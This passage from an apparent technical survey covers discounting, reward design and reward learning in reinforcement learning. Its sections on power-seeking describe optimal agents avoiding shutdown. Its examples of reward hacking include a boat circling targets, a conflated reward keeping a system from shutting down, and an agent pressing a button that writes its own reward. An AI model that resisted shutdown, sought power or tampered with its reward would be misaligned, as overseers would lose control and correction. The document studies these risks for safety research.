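The trapdoor from the first section shows how this can happen. It opens seven times in ten, which makes left the better choice at γ = 0.9. Suppose an agent that plans with γ = 0.9 does not know how often the trapdoor opens and has walked the path twice. There is a 51% chance that it got across at least once, in which case it estimates the value of going right at 4.05 or more and wrongly goes right. An agent that plans with γ = 0.5 goes left whatever it has seen, because even a perfectly safe path would be worth only 2.5.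 It would also go left if there were no trapdoor, when left would be the wrong choice.

Jiang and colleagues generalise this by counting policies. They fix the rewards, let the transition probabilities vary freely, and ask how many policies would be optimal for at least one choice of probabilities. If γ = 0 and there are no ties, the only such policy is the one that always takes the highest immediate reward. Raising γ adds policies to this set and removes none. Near γ = 1, unless every state offers the maximum reward, the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) of the |A|^|S| possible policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With two actions and ten states, that is at least 256 out of 1,024. A smaller set leaves less room for *overfitting*, which here means choosing a policy that fits chance patterns in the data.

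They also prove a bound on the loss from planning with γ when the true discount factor is γ*. With probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ R(γ* − γ) / [(1 − γ*)(1 − γ)] + 2R / (1 − γ)² × √[log(2|S||A|N/δ) / 2n]

R is the largest possible reward, n is the number of samples for each state and action, and N is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first term is the loss from being short-sighted, which falls to zero as γ approaches γ*. The second is the loss from the inaccurate model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The bound explains why an intermediate γ might be best, but it is too loose to help find it. With γ* = 0.99 and γ = 0.6, the first term alone is 97.5R, while no policy can be worth more than 100R.

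The experiments are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random decision problems with ten states and two actions, set the true discount factor to 0.99, and gave the planner between 5 and 50 short sequences of experience. On average, the best γ for planning rose with the amount of data but stayed below 0.65 even with the most data. The pattern was similar in RockSample, a larger problem where the planner had an accurate simulator but could sample only a limited number of futures. An intermediate planning depth did best, and the best depth increased with the number of samples.

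These random problems probably make short horizons look better than they should. Each action leads to one of five randomly chosen states, so a choice made now barely affects where the agent is several steps later. If the only large reward lay at the end of a long corridor, a planner with γ = 0.6 would ignore it however good its data was. Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing γ by testing candidates on data held back from planning, and don't recommend any fixed value. In their experiments, this method came close to the best fixed γ for each amount of data.

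### Discounting as regularisation

A method that discourages a learner from fitting noise is a form of *regularisation*. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which form a lower γ corresponds to in temporal-difference learning. If the true discount factor is γ* and the algorithm uses a lower γ, its estimates follow exactly the same path as those of an algorithm that uses γ* and adds the penalty

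λV(s)², with λ = (γ* − γ) / 2γ

provided that the second algorithm also multiplies its rewards by γ*/γ and its learning rate by γ/γ*. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 gives λ = 0.05. The penalty pulls large value estimates toward zero, which limits the damage from a few lucky returns.

In tests on 1,000 random 4 × 4 grids, a lower γ made value estimates more accurate when data was scarce. An ordinary penalty on the size of the parameters did about as well, so the short horizon itself does not seem essential. The benefit was greater when the data covered the states evenly.

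The method depends on even coverage because the penalty applies each time the agent updates a state. States that the agent rarely visits get little regularisation and states it never visits get none, even though their estimates are the least reliable. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (2024) finds the same problem in planning, where a lower γ acts like a prior belief that is strongest for the actions with the most data.

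A theorem in *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) helps explain this. Planning with a discount factor of (1 − ε)γ is equivalent to planning with γ in a world where each action has probability ε of sending the agent to a random state. The random jump has the same expected value wherever it starts, so it does not affect which action is best. But ε is the same for every action, however many times the agent has tried that action.

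### When a convenient γ makes the wrong policy optimal

Knox calls one consequence of this "misalignment by discounting". Even if the reward function is right and the agent learns the optimal policy perfectly, the designer may not want that policy.

One of Knox's examples has two loops that start from the same state. The left loop gives a reward of 1 and then 0, and the right loop gives 0 and then 2. If the agent repeats one loop forever, the right loop gives twice as much reward in the long run. But with a discount factor of γ, the left loop is worth 1/(1 − γ²) and the right loop 2γ/(1 − γ²), so the left loop is optimal when γ is below 0.5.

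No sensible designer would set γ that low, but longer loops raise the switching point. If each loop takes five steps, with the reward of 1 on the first step of one loop and the reward of 2 on the last step of the other, the agent needs a γ above 0.84 to choose correctly. With 100-step loops, it needs a γ above 0.993. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits Schwartz with the general result that for any γ below 1, there may be problems in which discounted learning misses the best long-run policy.

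Discounting can even make it optimal for an agent never to reach its goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) describes a row of six positions with the goal at one end. Starting from the other end, the five moves to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while pushing against the wall costs 1 per step and leaves the agent where it is. Without discounting, reaching the goal costs 15 and pushing against the wall forever has infinite cost. With γ = 0.9, reaching the goal costs about 11.4 and pushing forever costs 10, so the optimal policy is to push forever. The same policy is optimal for every γ below about 0.916.

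Discounting can also distort the objective in tasks that end. Say a designer wants a robot to reach its charger as quickly as possible on average and gives it a reward of −1 per step. Without discounting, the return is minus the number of steps. At γ = 0.99, a route that always takes 100 steps has a return of −63.4, while a route that takes 10 or 250 steps with equal probability has an expected return of −50.7. The discounted robot therefore picks the second route, even though it takes 130 steps on average, because most of the extra delay in the 250-step case falls outside its effective horizon.

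Knox recommends leaving the problem itself undiscounted whenever episodes end on their own, a practice that is also common in language-model training. The algorithm can still discount as long as the designer judges the policy by its undiscounted return. For tasks that don't end, Knox considers some discounting undesirable but seemingly necessary.

### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

In tasks without an end, the agent can instead maximise its *average reward*, the total reward divided by the number of steps as that number goes to infinity. This criterion doesn't require choosing a γ. Knox's left loop averages 0.5 per step and the right one averages 1, so the right loop is optimal.

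But a reward received only a finite number of times does not affect the average. If two equally long routes lead into the right loop and one of them passes a reward of 100, both have the same average reward. *Blackwell optimality*, which dates back to Blackwell's work in 1962, distinguishes them. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1, and only the policy that takes the route with the 100 meets this condition. Every Blackwell-optimal policy maximises average reward, but some policies that maximise average reward, such as taking the other route, are not Blackwell-optimal.

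Every finite Markov decision process has at least one Blackwell-optimal policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik outline the proof, which generalises the calculation at the fork. For any two policies and any starting state, the difference between their values is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Such a ratio is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many points, so the better policy can change only finitely many times as γ rises. Because there are finitely many policies and states, the last change happens at some γ below 1. Any policy that is optimal just above that point stays optimal for every larger γ below 1. At the fork, the difference is 10γ² − 3, so the only change is at γ ≈ 0.55, and going right is Blackwell-optimal.

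Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that when the discount factor γ is above some threshold, *every* optimal policy for the discounted problem is Blackwell-optimal, and they give a formula for a γ guaranteed to exceed it. To use the formula, a designer needs to know the rewards and transition probabilities, which must be rational numbers.

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that the threshold depends on how long actions take to have their effects, which a learning agent usually doesn't know in advance. Setting γ extremely close to 1 to be safe doesn't work well, because it makes most algorithms less stable.

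Average-reward algorithms avoid the choice of a discount factor. They typically subtract an estimate of the average reward from each reward, so that the agent learns how much better or worse than average things will go. But a tiny change to a policy can cause a large jump in the average reward that the agent is trying to improve. For example, a policy that keeps the agent in a good loop forever may average 1 per step. If the agent has even a one-in-a-million chance per step of falling into a pit with no reward and no way out, the average is exactly 0, because the agent is certain to fall in eventually. Many average-reward algorithms rule out such cases by assumption, and Grand-Clément and Petrik note that some of these assumptions are very hard to check even with a complete model.

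### Naik and colleagues' objection to discounting

Naik and colleagues raise a more basic objection to discounting in tasks without an end, which is that none of the policies an agent can represent may be optimal. The standard definition calls a policy optimal if no other policy has a higher value in *any* state. With a table, such a policy always exists, because the agent can choose its action in each state separately. A neural network that cannot represent every policy may have to compromise between states. Suppose it can represent only two policies. One has a value of 10 in state A and 2 in state B, and the other has 2 in A and 10 in B. Each has a lower value than the other in one state, so neither is optimal under this definition.

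To choose between them, the designer has to decide how much each state matters. One option is to count only the states where the agent starts. Naik and colleagues object that an agent that runs forever may never return to those states, so this gives too much importance to the beginning of its life. Another option is to weight each state by how often the policy visits it. In that case γ drops out. If the agent is in a typical state now, it can expect the average reward r̄ at every later step, so the weighted value is

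r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄ / (1 − γ)

The policy with the highest average reward then wins for every γ.

Common algorithms choose the best action from the agent's current state instead of maximising this weighted value. In Knox's loops at γ = 0.4, going left from the starting state is worth 1.19 and going right 0.95, so Q-learning settles on the left loop, even though the right loop is worth more when weighted by visits (1.67 against 0.83). Naik and colleagues conclude that changing γ changes the problem these algorithms solve, so it is more than a tuning parameter.

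The title of Naik and colleagues' paper overstates its argument. Discounted return from a fixed set of starting states is a good objective, and a natural one for episodic tasks. Naik and colleagues accept that other fixed weightings of states may be useful in some applications. They show that discounting alone does not define a best policy when the agent cannot represent every policy, so someone has to supply the weights.

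### Optimal policies that keep options open

An agent with a short horizon has little reason to prepare for the future, but one with a long horizon may benefit from staying operational and keeping its options open, whatever its goal. Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that intelligent agents would therefore tend to seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned this argument into theorems about Markov decision processes.

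A small example shows how γ affects which action is optimal. An agent can go left into a shutdown state, where it stays forever, or right through a corridor to a choice of two states, where it stays forever in whichever it picks. Each state, including the corridor, has its own reward, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, which the agent receives at every step it spends there. With γ = 0, only the next state counts, so left and right are equally likely to be best. As γ approaches 1, only the final states count, and two of the three are on the right, so the probability that right is best approaches 2/3. For values of γ between 0 and 1, that probability is 1/2 + γ/6.

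The effect is larger when there are more options, if they lie within the agent's horizon. Suppose 99 final states lie beyond a corridor of 20 states. Going right is best with probability 0.56 at γ = 0.9, 0.90 at γ = 0.99, and 0.99 as γ approaches 1. A shorter horizon weakens the incentive to avoid shutdown in this example, which is one reason researchers have tested training with γ = 0 as a safety measure.

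Turner and colleagues measure how much a state lets an agent achieve by averaging its optimal value over many reward functions. They leave out the reward of the state itself, which the agent can no longer influence, and rescale the result:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

In the smaller example, the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random reward. The corridor state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random rewards.

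The theorems start from any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states, so they do not require random rewards. An action "tends to" be optimal if it is optimal in at least as many of these shuffles as the alternative is. If the three final states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order and γ is close to 1, going right is best in four of the six orders.

Some of the theorems hold for every γ but require a strict symmetry. The futures available on the right must include a step-for-step copy of those on the left. Even the small example fails this test, because the agent reaches its final state one step later on the right. Other theorems apply to agents that maximise average reward, which Turner and colleagues treat as the case γ = 1. For these agents, only the situations in which they can remain forever matter, not the route there. This requirement is much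 easier to meet and leads to the best-known result, that policies that maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown if shutdown is a state with no way out and the agent could remain in several other states.

In Pac-Man, for example, when going left means death, most reward functions favour going right, including ones unrelated to the game's score. This is because a living player can still reach thousands of different outcomes.

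For γ slightly below 1, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources. They do prove that an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so at discount factors close enough to 1, because POWER changes smoothly with γ. But more POWER doesn't always make an action optimal. In one of their examples, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of random reward functions.

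Here, "most" comes from counting every shuffle equally. That count doesn't show which reward functions designers choose, and designers try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but warn that it may be hard to find a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

The most serious objection is that the theorems describe optimal policies, but training rarely produces one. The agent in the previous section that never explored the path to the 10 kept going left, although going right was optimal. It would have done the same if going left had led to shutdown. The theorems also assume a finite environment that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues accept these limits and state that they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

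Later work relaxes the assumption of optimality. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the results about POWER to policies within a small margin ε of optimal. This extension is useful only if there is reason to think that training gets that close to optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with *retargetability*, which means that changing a parameter of the decision-making process can redirect its choices. In one of the paper's examples, a procedure receives a number from 1 to 6 and chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. It optimises nothing, but five of the six settings lead to B. A procedure that always chooses A is not retargetable, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

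Reinforcement learning is useful because changing the reward can change the policy, so many training processes are probably retargetable to some degree. But the result still describes what happens across most parameter settings. It can make power-seeking a reasonable default expectation when little else is known about an agent. To predict what a particular trained agent will do, researchers also need to know what its training rewarded, which situations it met, and what it learned from them.

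## When a reward already contains value

In the fork example, state S1 is valuable only because of the later reward. A designer may see reaching S1 as progress and award the agent a few points for it. These points do no harm, because the agent passes through S1 only once and going right was already the better choice. If the agent could stay in S1 and collect the points at every step, it might never go on to the reward of 10.

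*Reward-value conflation* means treating a state as rewarding in itself because one expects reward to follow it. Marklund and colleagues define it exactly. Let r be the true reward, which expresses what a person wants as an end, and let V* be the value function of the optimal policy. A proxy reward r̂ conflates the two if it is a mixture of them:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV*

The degree of conflation, β, is greater than 0 and at most 1. The definition allows the designer to multiply r̂ by a positive number or add a constant to it, since neither changes which policy has the highest average reward. Marklund and colleagues judge policies by average reward, so they measure V* relative to that average. The difference in V* between two states is how much more total reward an agent can expect from starting in one instead of the other.

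### A three-state example

The environment in the paper has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and a goal state with a large reward M. The agent receives the reward of whatever state it is in and can choose to move or to stay. Moving from the common state to the intermediate state succeeds only with a small probability ε at each step, so it usually takes many attempts. Moving out of the intermediate state always leads to the goal, and from the goal the agent always returns to the common state.

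Let M = 20 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves spends on average 100 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. Each round of 102 steps earns 20 − 1 = 19, so the average reward is about 0.19 per step. The designer wants this policy. The worst policy goes to the intermediate state and stays there, earning an average of −1 per step.

Now suppose the proxy reward is correct except in the intermediate state, where it is 1 instead of −1.

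| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Go to the intermediate state and stay | 1 | −1 |

The policy with the highest proxy reward is the worst possible policy by the true reward. The agent can collect a proxy reward of 1 at every step, which adds up to more than the 20 it can collect only about once in 102 steps.

A little conflation is enough to produce this proxy. Relative to the common state, the intermediate state has a value of 18.6 and the goal 19.8. The intermediate state is worth almost as much because the goal is only one step away. With β = 0.1, the proxy reward in the intermediate state is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.6 = 0.96, while the proxy reward at the goal stays very close to 20. Once β exceeds about 0.06, the agent stays in the intermediate state instead of moving on to the goal.

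### When conflation is dangerous

An appendix by Marklund and colleagues gives the condition under which staying is optimal. The proxy reward of the intermediate state must be higher than that of the common state, and it must satisfy

r̂(intermediate) > [r̂(common) + ε r̂(goal)] / (1 + ε)

With ε = 0.01 and a goal reward of 20, the right-hand side is about 0.2. With ε = 1/15, it is 1.25, and a round takes only 17 steps. Under a proxy reward that gives 1 in the intermediate state, an agent that always moves averages 21/17, or about 1.24, per step. That is more than it would get by staying, so the same mistake in the reward does no harm.

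The paper's first theorem covers environments where the goal is very valuable (large M) and hard to reach again (small ε). For any minimum degree of conflation β, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises the proxy has a true average reward of −1. No amount of conflation is therefore safe in every version of the environment, though each version tolerates some. The proof uses ε below β/3 and M above 9/β², which for β = 0.1 means a goal reward of more than 900. These bounds are cautious, since a goal reward of 20 was already enough at ε = 0.01.

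Marklund and colleagues name two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation:

- Some states offer high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Some states have high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

They prove the theorem only for the three-state example and leave a general version to future work. They also acknowledge that a real system's reward function is unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V*.

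The result also depends on a long horizon. If the agent discounts with γ = 0.9, staying in the intermediate state is worth 10 under the proxy and moving on is worth about 20, so the agent moves on. Staying is better only when γ is above about 0.96. A low γ therefore protects against an incorrect reward here, although in Knox's loops it made the agent choose wrongly under a correct one. This protection is relevant to proposals that use an overseer's approval as the reward.

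### Agents that stopped at the means

Several older experiments with games and simulations follow this pattern. In 2018 Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with reward functions learned from human feedback. One game was Montezuma's Revenge, in which DQN had scored 0. As Marklund and colleagues describe it, the agent had to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. Completing the level ended the game, but the agent could stand on the top rung indefinitely. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A video of the run shows a high proxy reward as the agent moves up the ladder, which suggests that the learned reward for climbing already included the reward expected afterward.

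In Private Eye, another game from the same study, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, and the learned reward function kept giving it reward. Sometimes the agent jumped toward the suspect and missed. Marklund and colleagues count the apparent reward for these near misses as a separate error, because a near miss doesn't bring the agent any closer to catching the suspect.

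In other cases people wrote the faulty reward themselves. In 2016, Amodei and Clark described a boat race in which the designers wanted fast laps but rewarded the boat for hitting targets along the course. The boat learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing a lap. In a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, an agent steering a simulated bicycle received reward for getting closer to a destination and learned to circle it at varying distances.

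These cases show that agents do get stuck in this way, but people retell them because they went wrong, so they are poor evidence of how often it happens. We also can't measure the degree of conflation, because nobody calculated V* for these cases. In each case the agent did well on the reward it was trained on, so the fault lay in the reward. Agents that hoard keys, by contrast, were trained on a correct reward.

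Marklund and colleagues also describe two hypothetical cases. In the first, an AI therapist treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking them to resist a compulsion, first for a minute and then for longer. If its reward function gives reward for the short exercises, and a cured patient stops coming, the therapist gets more reward by repeating those exercises forever. In the second, a user wants an AI system to shut down. A conflated reward would reward the system for each step toward shutting down, so it might stay on to keep taking such steps. It would then be avoiding shutdown because approaching shutdown has become an end in itself, whereas the power-seeking argument in the previous section treated avoiding shutdown as a means to other goals.

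### Adding value without changing the best policy

Circling can pay only if moving away from the destination costs the bicycle less than moving closer earns. If the two were equal, a full circle would earn nothing. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell turned this idea into a general method, *potential-based shaping*. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and adds this bonus to each reward:

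γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains potential when it enters a state and pays it back when it leaves. Over several steps, the potentials of the states in between cancel, leaving only

−Φ(first state) + γᵀΦ(last state)

where T is the number of steps. The last term disappears if the designer sets the potential to 0 after the episode ends, or if the task runs forever with discounting and the potentials are bounded. Only −Φ(first state) is left, and the agent can't change where it started. The bonus therefore shifts every policy's value from that state by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. This holds even if Φ is a poor guess at the true values, although a good guess makes learning faster.

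In the three-state example, without discounting and with the relative values as potentials, the agent gets a bonus of 18.6 for entering the intermediate state and another 1.2 for going on to the goal, then loses 19.8 when it returns to the common state. The bonuses over a full round therefore add up to zero. If the agent stays in the intermediate state, it gets no bonus and receives only the true reward of −1, whereas the conflated reward rewarded it for every step it spent there.

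With γ = 0.9, the optimal values in the fork example are 8.1 for the fork, 9 for S1 and 10 for S2. Using these values as potentials changes the reward for going left to 3 + 0 − 8.1 = −5.1 and the reward for going right to 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0. The rewards for leaving S1 and S2 also become 0. These new rewards are the advantages under the optimal policy. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is true in general and proves that using the exact optimal advantage as the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

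In every state, the best action has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one. The highest possible return from any state is therefore 0, and the agent gets it by choosing the action with the highest immediate reward. The discount factor no longer matters, so even an agent with γ = 0 would compare −5.1 with 0 and go right.

The advantages of other policies also work as rewards, as long as the agent keeps the same γ. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) prove in *Choice between Partial Trajectories* that replacing a reward with the advantages of any fixed policy lowers the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount. At the fork, the coin-flip policy's advantages are −2.55 for left and +2.55 for right. With these as rewards, always going right is worth 2.55 instead of 8.1, and always going left is worth −2.55 instead of 3. Both values fall by 5.55, the value of the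 fork under the coin-flip policy.

### Learning a reward from people's choices

Designers often learn the reward function from people instead of writing it. A person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one, and an algorithm looks for a reward function that explains many such choices. The standard method, which Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, adds up the rewards in each clip to get its *partial return*. It assumes that

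P(first clip preferred) = σ(partial return of first clip − partial return of second clip)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so equal partial returns give a probability of one half. The method then searches for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

This assumes that people ignore what would happen after the clip ends. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may prefer the taste of ice cream but want to be healthy. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second, but it can't tell from her choice alone which case applies.

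Suppose people instead judge a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, which is the reward during the clip plus the value of the state in which it ends. Take two clips that start in the same state and last one step. The reward in the starting state is the same for both, so only the values of the two end states affect the person's choice. The algorithm doesn't know this and attributes the preference to a difference in reward. It fits the choices best when

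r̂(end of first clip) − r̂(end of second clip) = V*(end of first clip) − V*(end of second clip)

The paper's second theorem follows from this equation. If the comparisons link all the states, directly or through other states, and there is unlimited data, the learned reward equals V* plus a constant. The algorithm has learned the value function and uses it as a reward, which is conflation with β = 1.

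In the three-state example, with the common state set to 0, the learned reward is 18.6 for the intermediate state and 19.8 for the goal. By this measure, staying in the intermediate state averages 18.6 and always moving averages 0.38. Complete conflation also does harm in much milder environments. Another theorem shows that staying scores higher than moving whenever the goal reward M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is only about 1.01 at ε = 0.01. If M is 20, staying scores higher for any ε below about 0.93. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment in that case too, although these theorems don't cover it.

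### Separating goals from beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy propose that the algorithm should estimate both a reward function r̂ and a value function V̂ from the same choices. It scores each clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the sum of the clip's rewards plus the value of its final state. The agent then maximises r̂ alone. The data can separate the two functions because rewards count at every step of a clip, while value counts only at the end. If two clips end in the same state, V̂ cancels and the choice between them depends only on reward.

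The person's value function may also be wrong. In one example, a robot is on a grid with treasure to its right. Someone who wrongly believes that the grid wraps around may prefer a clip in which the robot moves left, expecting it to come out on the right next to the treasure. An algorithm that treats this choice as a correct judgement of advantage will infer a large reward at the left edge. The bootstrapped-return model can instead attribute the choice to the person's high V̂ there and still place the reward at the treasure.

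The supporting theorem mainly assumes that a reward function can express what the person wants, and that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the whole future they imagine beginning with that clip. Under these assumptions, whenever r̂ and V̂ together reproduce the person's preferences between clips, r̂ ranks futures as the person does, even if the person imagined those futures incorrectly.

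Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner. One of them believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The two people made different choices between paired clips, but the algorithm recovered the same reward function from both. When the clips in each pair ended in different states, it needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when value estimates were larger, and faster when all the clips ended in the same state.

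The next table gives their analysis of what happens when the algorithm's assumption is wrong. "Yes" means that, with unlimited data, the learned reward matches the person's goals.

| What the person judges by | Algorithm assumes partial return | Algorithm assumes advantage | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advantage | Only if the person's beliefs are correct | Only if the person's beliefs are correct | Only if the person's beliefs are correct |
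| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption of the three, but it doesn't help when people judge by advantage and misunderstand the environment. The experiment was also an easy test, since the simulated people chose according to the same model that the algorithm fitted. It used 15,000 comparisons for a grid with 25 squares, which is a lot to ask of real people.

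### People who judge actions

Some evidence suggests that people judge actions by something like advantage. Ho, Littman, Cushman and Austerweil studied how people teach with rewards and punishments in 2015. According to Marklund and colleagues, they found that people's feedback often indicates how good an action is compared with the best one available, rather than the immediate reward. They also showed that an agent that treats this feedback as reward can have an incentive to stay in states that are not rewarding. *The cultural evolution of teaching* lists Ho and colleagues among the psychologists who see human teaching as communication that relies on mindreading by both teacher and pupil.

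Such feedback can create a loop. Suppose a trainer gives a robot dog +1 for each step toward a door and −0.5 for each step away. The dog earns 0.5 every time it steps back and then forward, so it can collect points forever without going through the door. The trainer ranked the two actions correctly, but exact advantages would give 0 for a step toward the door and a negative number for a step away, so the loop would lose points.

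Knox and colleagues studied what happens when an algorithm learns advantages from people's choices but treats them as rewards. They assume that people judge a clip by its *regret*, which is the negated sum of its optimal advantages. For example, suppose a task gives a reward of −1 per step, and a person compares two clips of two steps each. The agent heads straight for the goal in one clip and moves away from it in the other. Both clips have a partial return of −2, but the regret is 0 for the first and 4 for the second, so most people would presumably prefer the first. Knox and others had found in earlier work that regret explained human choices better than partial return did.

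If people choose by regret, the standard method learns an approximation of the optimal advantage. The exact advantage would be harmless as a reward, but the approximation may not be. When the two clips in each pair are equally long, adding a constant to every step's score doesn't change the predicted choices, so the data can't determine that constant. If the scores are 0.1 too high, the best action in each state earns 0.1 instead of 0, and an undiscounted agent may then collect the most reward by looping forever instead of finishing the task. If they are 0.1 too low, every step has a negative reward, and the agent may end the episode too early.

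To test this, Knox and colleagues simulated choices from the regret model in 90 small grid environments. They varied the number of choices in each training set (10, 100 or 1,000), the length of the clips (one or two steps) and whether the choices were noisy, which gave 1,080 runs. In each run they compared two agents. One picked the action with the highest learned advantage, and the other used the learned advantage as its reward and maximised the return.

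The two agents performed differently in only 75 runs, so the mistake was usually harmless in these grids. Knox and colleagues had used the highest total of learned scores around any loop (a path that returns to its starting state) to predict which agent would do better. The agent that maximises return never finishes if that total is positive and always finishes if it is negative. The prediction was right in 73 of the 75 runs, and in the other two both agents were close to optimal.

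Subtracting each state's highest score from the scores of all its actions makes the best action score exactly 0, and this removed the difference between the two agents. Knox and colleagues advise against doing this in practice, because it could change the optimal policy if people had in fact chosen by partial return. They prefer to extend the clips past the end of an episode with steps that have a reward of 0, which gives the algorithm a fixed reference point. In 30 random grids, this brought the highest score in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. They warn that a bias toward finishing or not finishing the episode often remains.

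Mistaking advantage for reward can speed up learning. In 100 grid worlds, Q-learning found good policies faster when it used the learned advantages as rewards than when it used the true reward, because each advantage immediately gave the agent most of the information it needed.

Knox and colleagues apply the same idea to chatbots trained on human preferences. The usual method trains the chatbot to give the reply with the highest learned score and ignores later turns of the conversation, which amounts to γ = 0. Ignoring later turns is hard to justify if the score is a reward, since the benefits of a good reply may come several turns later. If the score is an advantage, choosing the reply with the highest score is correct. The program is the same in both cases, so whether it is correct depends on what people had in mind when they compared the replies.

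### Experts who write rewards by hand

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched people who knew reinforcement learning as they designed rewards. The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1. The designer assigns one number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A simple, correct reward function gives 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 when it is.

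The 30 participants were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, 5 master's students and 7 advanced undergraduates from four American research universities. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and talked aloud while working. The designers of the best ten agents won a $10 bonus. The first 12 participants had a 6 × 6 grid and struggled with it, so the other 18 had a 4 × 4 grid.

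Booth and colleagues checked each reward function by calculating a near-optimal policy for it and comparing that policy's score with the score of the policy for the correct reward. This separates errors in the reward from failures of learning. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when the two were in opposite corners. So 53% of the participants had written a reward function that failed to express the task in at least one layout.

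One participant gave the agent a reward of −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for neither. These numbers sensibly rank how well the agent is doing. But the participant directly rewarded not being thirsty, which matters in this task only because it lets the agent eat. The optimal policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

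Another participant's reward function gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty. It worked when the food was in an adjacent corner but failed when the food was in the opposite corner, because the best policy was then to stay hungry but not thirsty. Distance has much the same effect here as ε in the three-state example. The longer the agent takes to reach the real reward, the more attractive it is to stay in the intermediate state that is also rewarded.

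Judging by their comments, 83% of participants chose rewards by how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues think overlooking this accumulation was the main cause of the faulty reward functions. They infer this from the transcripts and did not test it with a comparison group reminded that rewards add up. The participants were mostly students, and the study used only one task. Still, the task was very simple, and 97% of participants added rewards for intermediate progress even though every available algorithm could learn from the correct reward alone.

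Designers add such rewards to speed up learning, and they usually find them by trial and error. In a separate survey of 24 experts, 92% had designed their latest reward function that way. Booth and colleagues tested how well the results carry over to other settings by training Q-learning agents with 5,196 different reward functions for the food-and-water task. They ranked the functions by how well the agents did the real task during training. The rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. With one reward function, agents did about seven times as well at the real task at γ = 0.8 as at γ = 0.99.

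Many of the 30 participants also fitted their reward function too closely to their own algorithm and settings. Of the 22 who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a function that did much better than the submitted one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a loose definition of overfitting, because the discarded function had to do better with only one of the three.

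Booth and colleagues suggest that designers define two reward functions, one to state the task and one to help the algorithm learn. Knox similarly distinguishes the problem's discount factor from the algorithm's. With two reward functions, a designer can judge the trained agent by the first, and would then notice if the agent never leaves the water.

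## Whether a trained agent pursues reward or learned value

Now suppose the designer specifies the reward correctly and training goes well, so the agent always goes right at the fork. Afterwards someone installs a button next to the fork, which the agent has never pressed. Pressing it ends the episode and writes 100 into the memory location where the training program reads the agent's reward. Going right is still worth 8.1, so pressing the button is by far the best action if only the received reward counts, but it is worthless to the designer.

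Some researchers expect a sufficiently capable agent to press the button and make sure nobody takes it away. Others expect the agent to keep going right, because training strengthened that behaviour. Which it does depends largely on how it chooses its actions.

### The case for expecting agents to seize their reward

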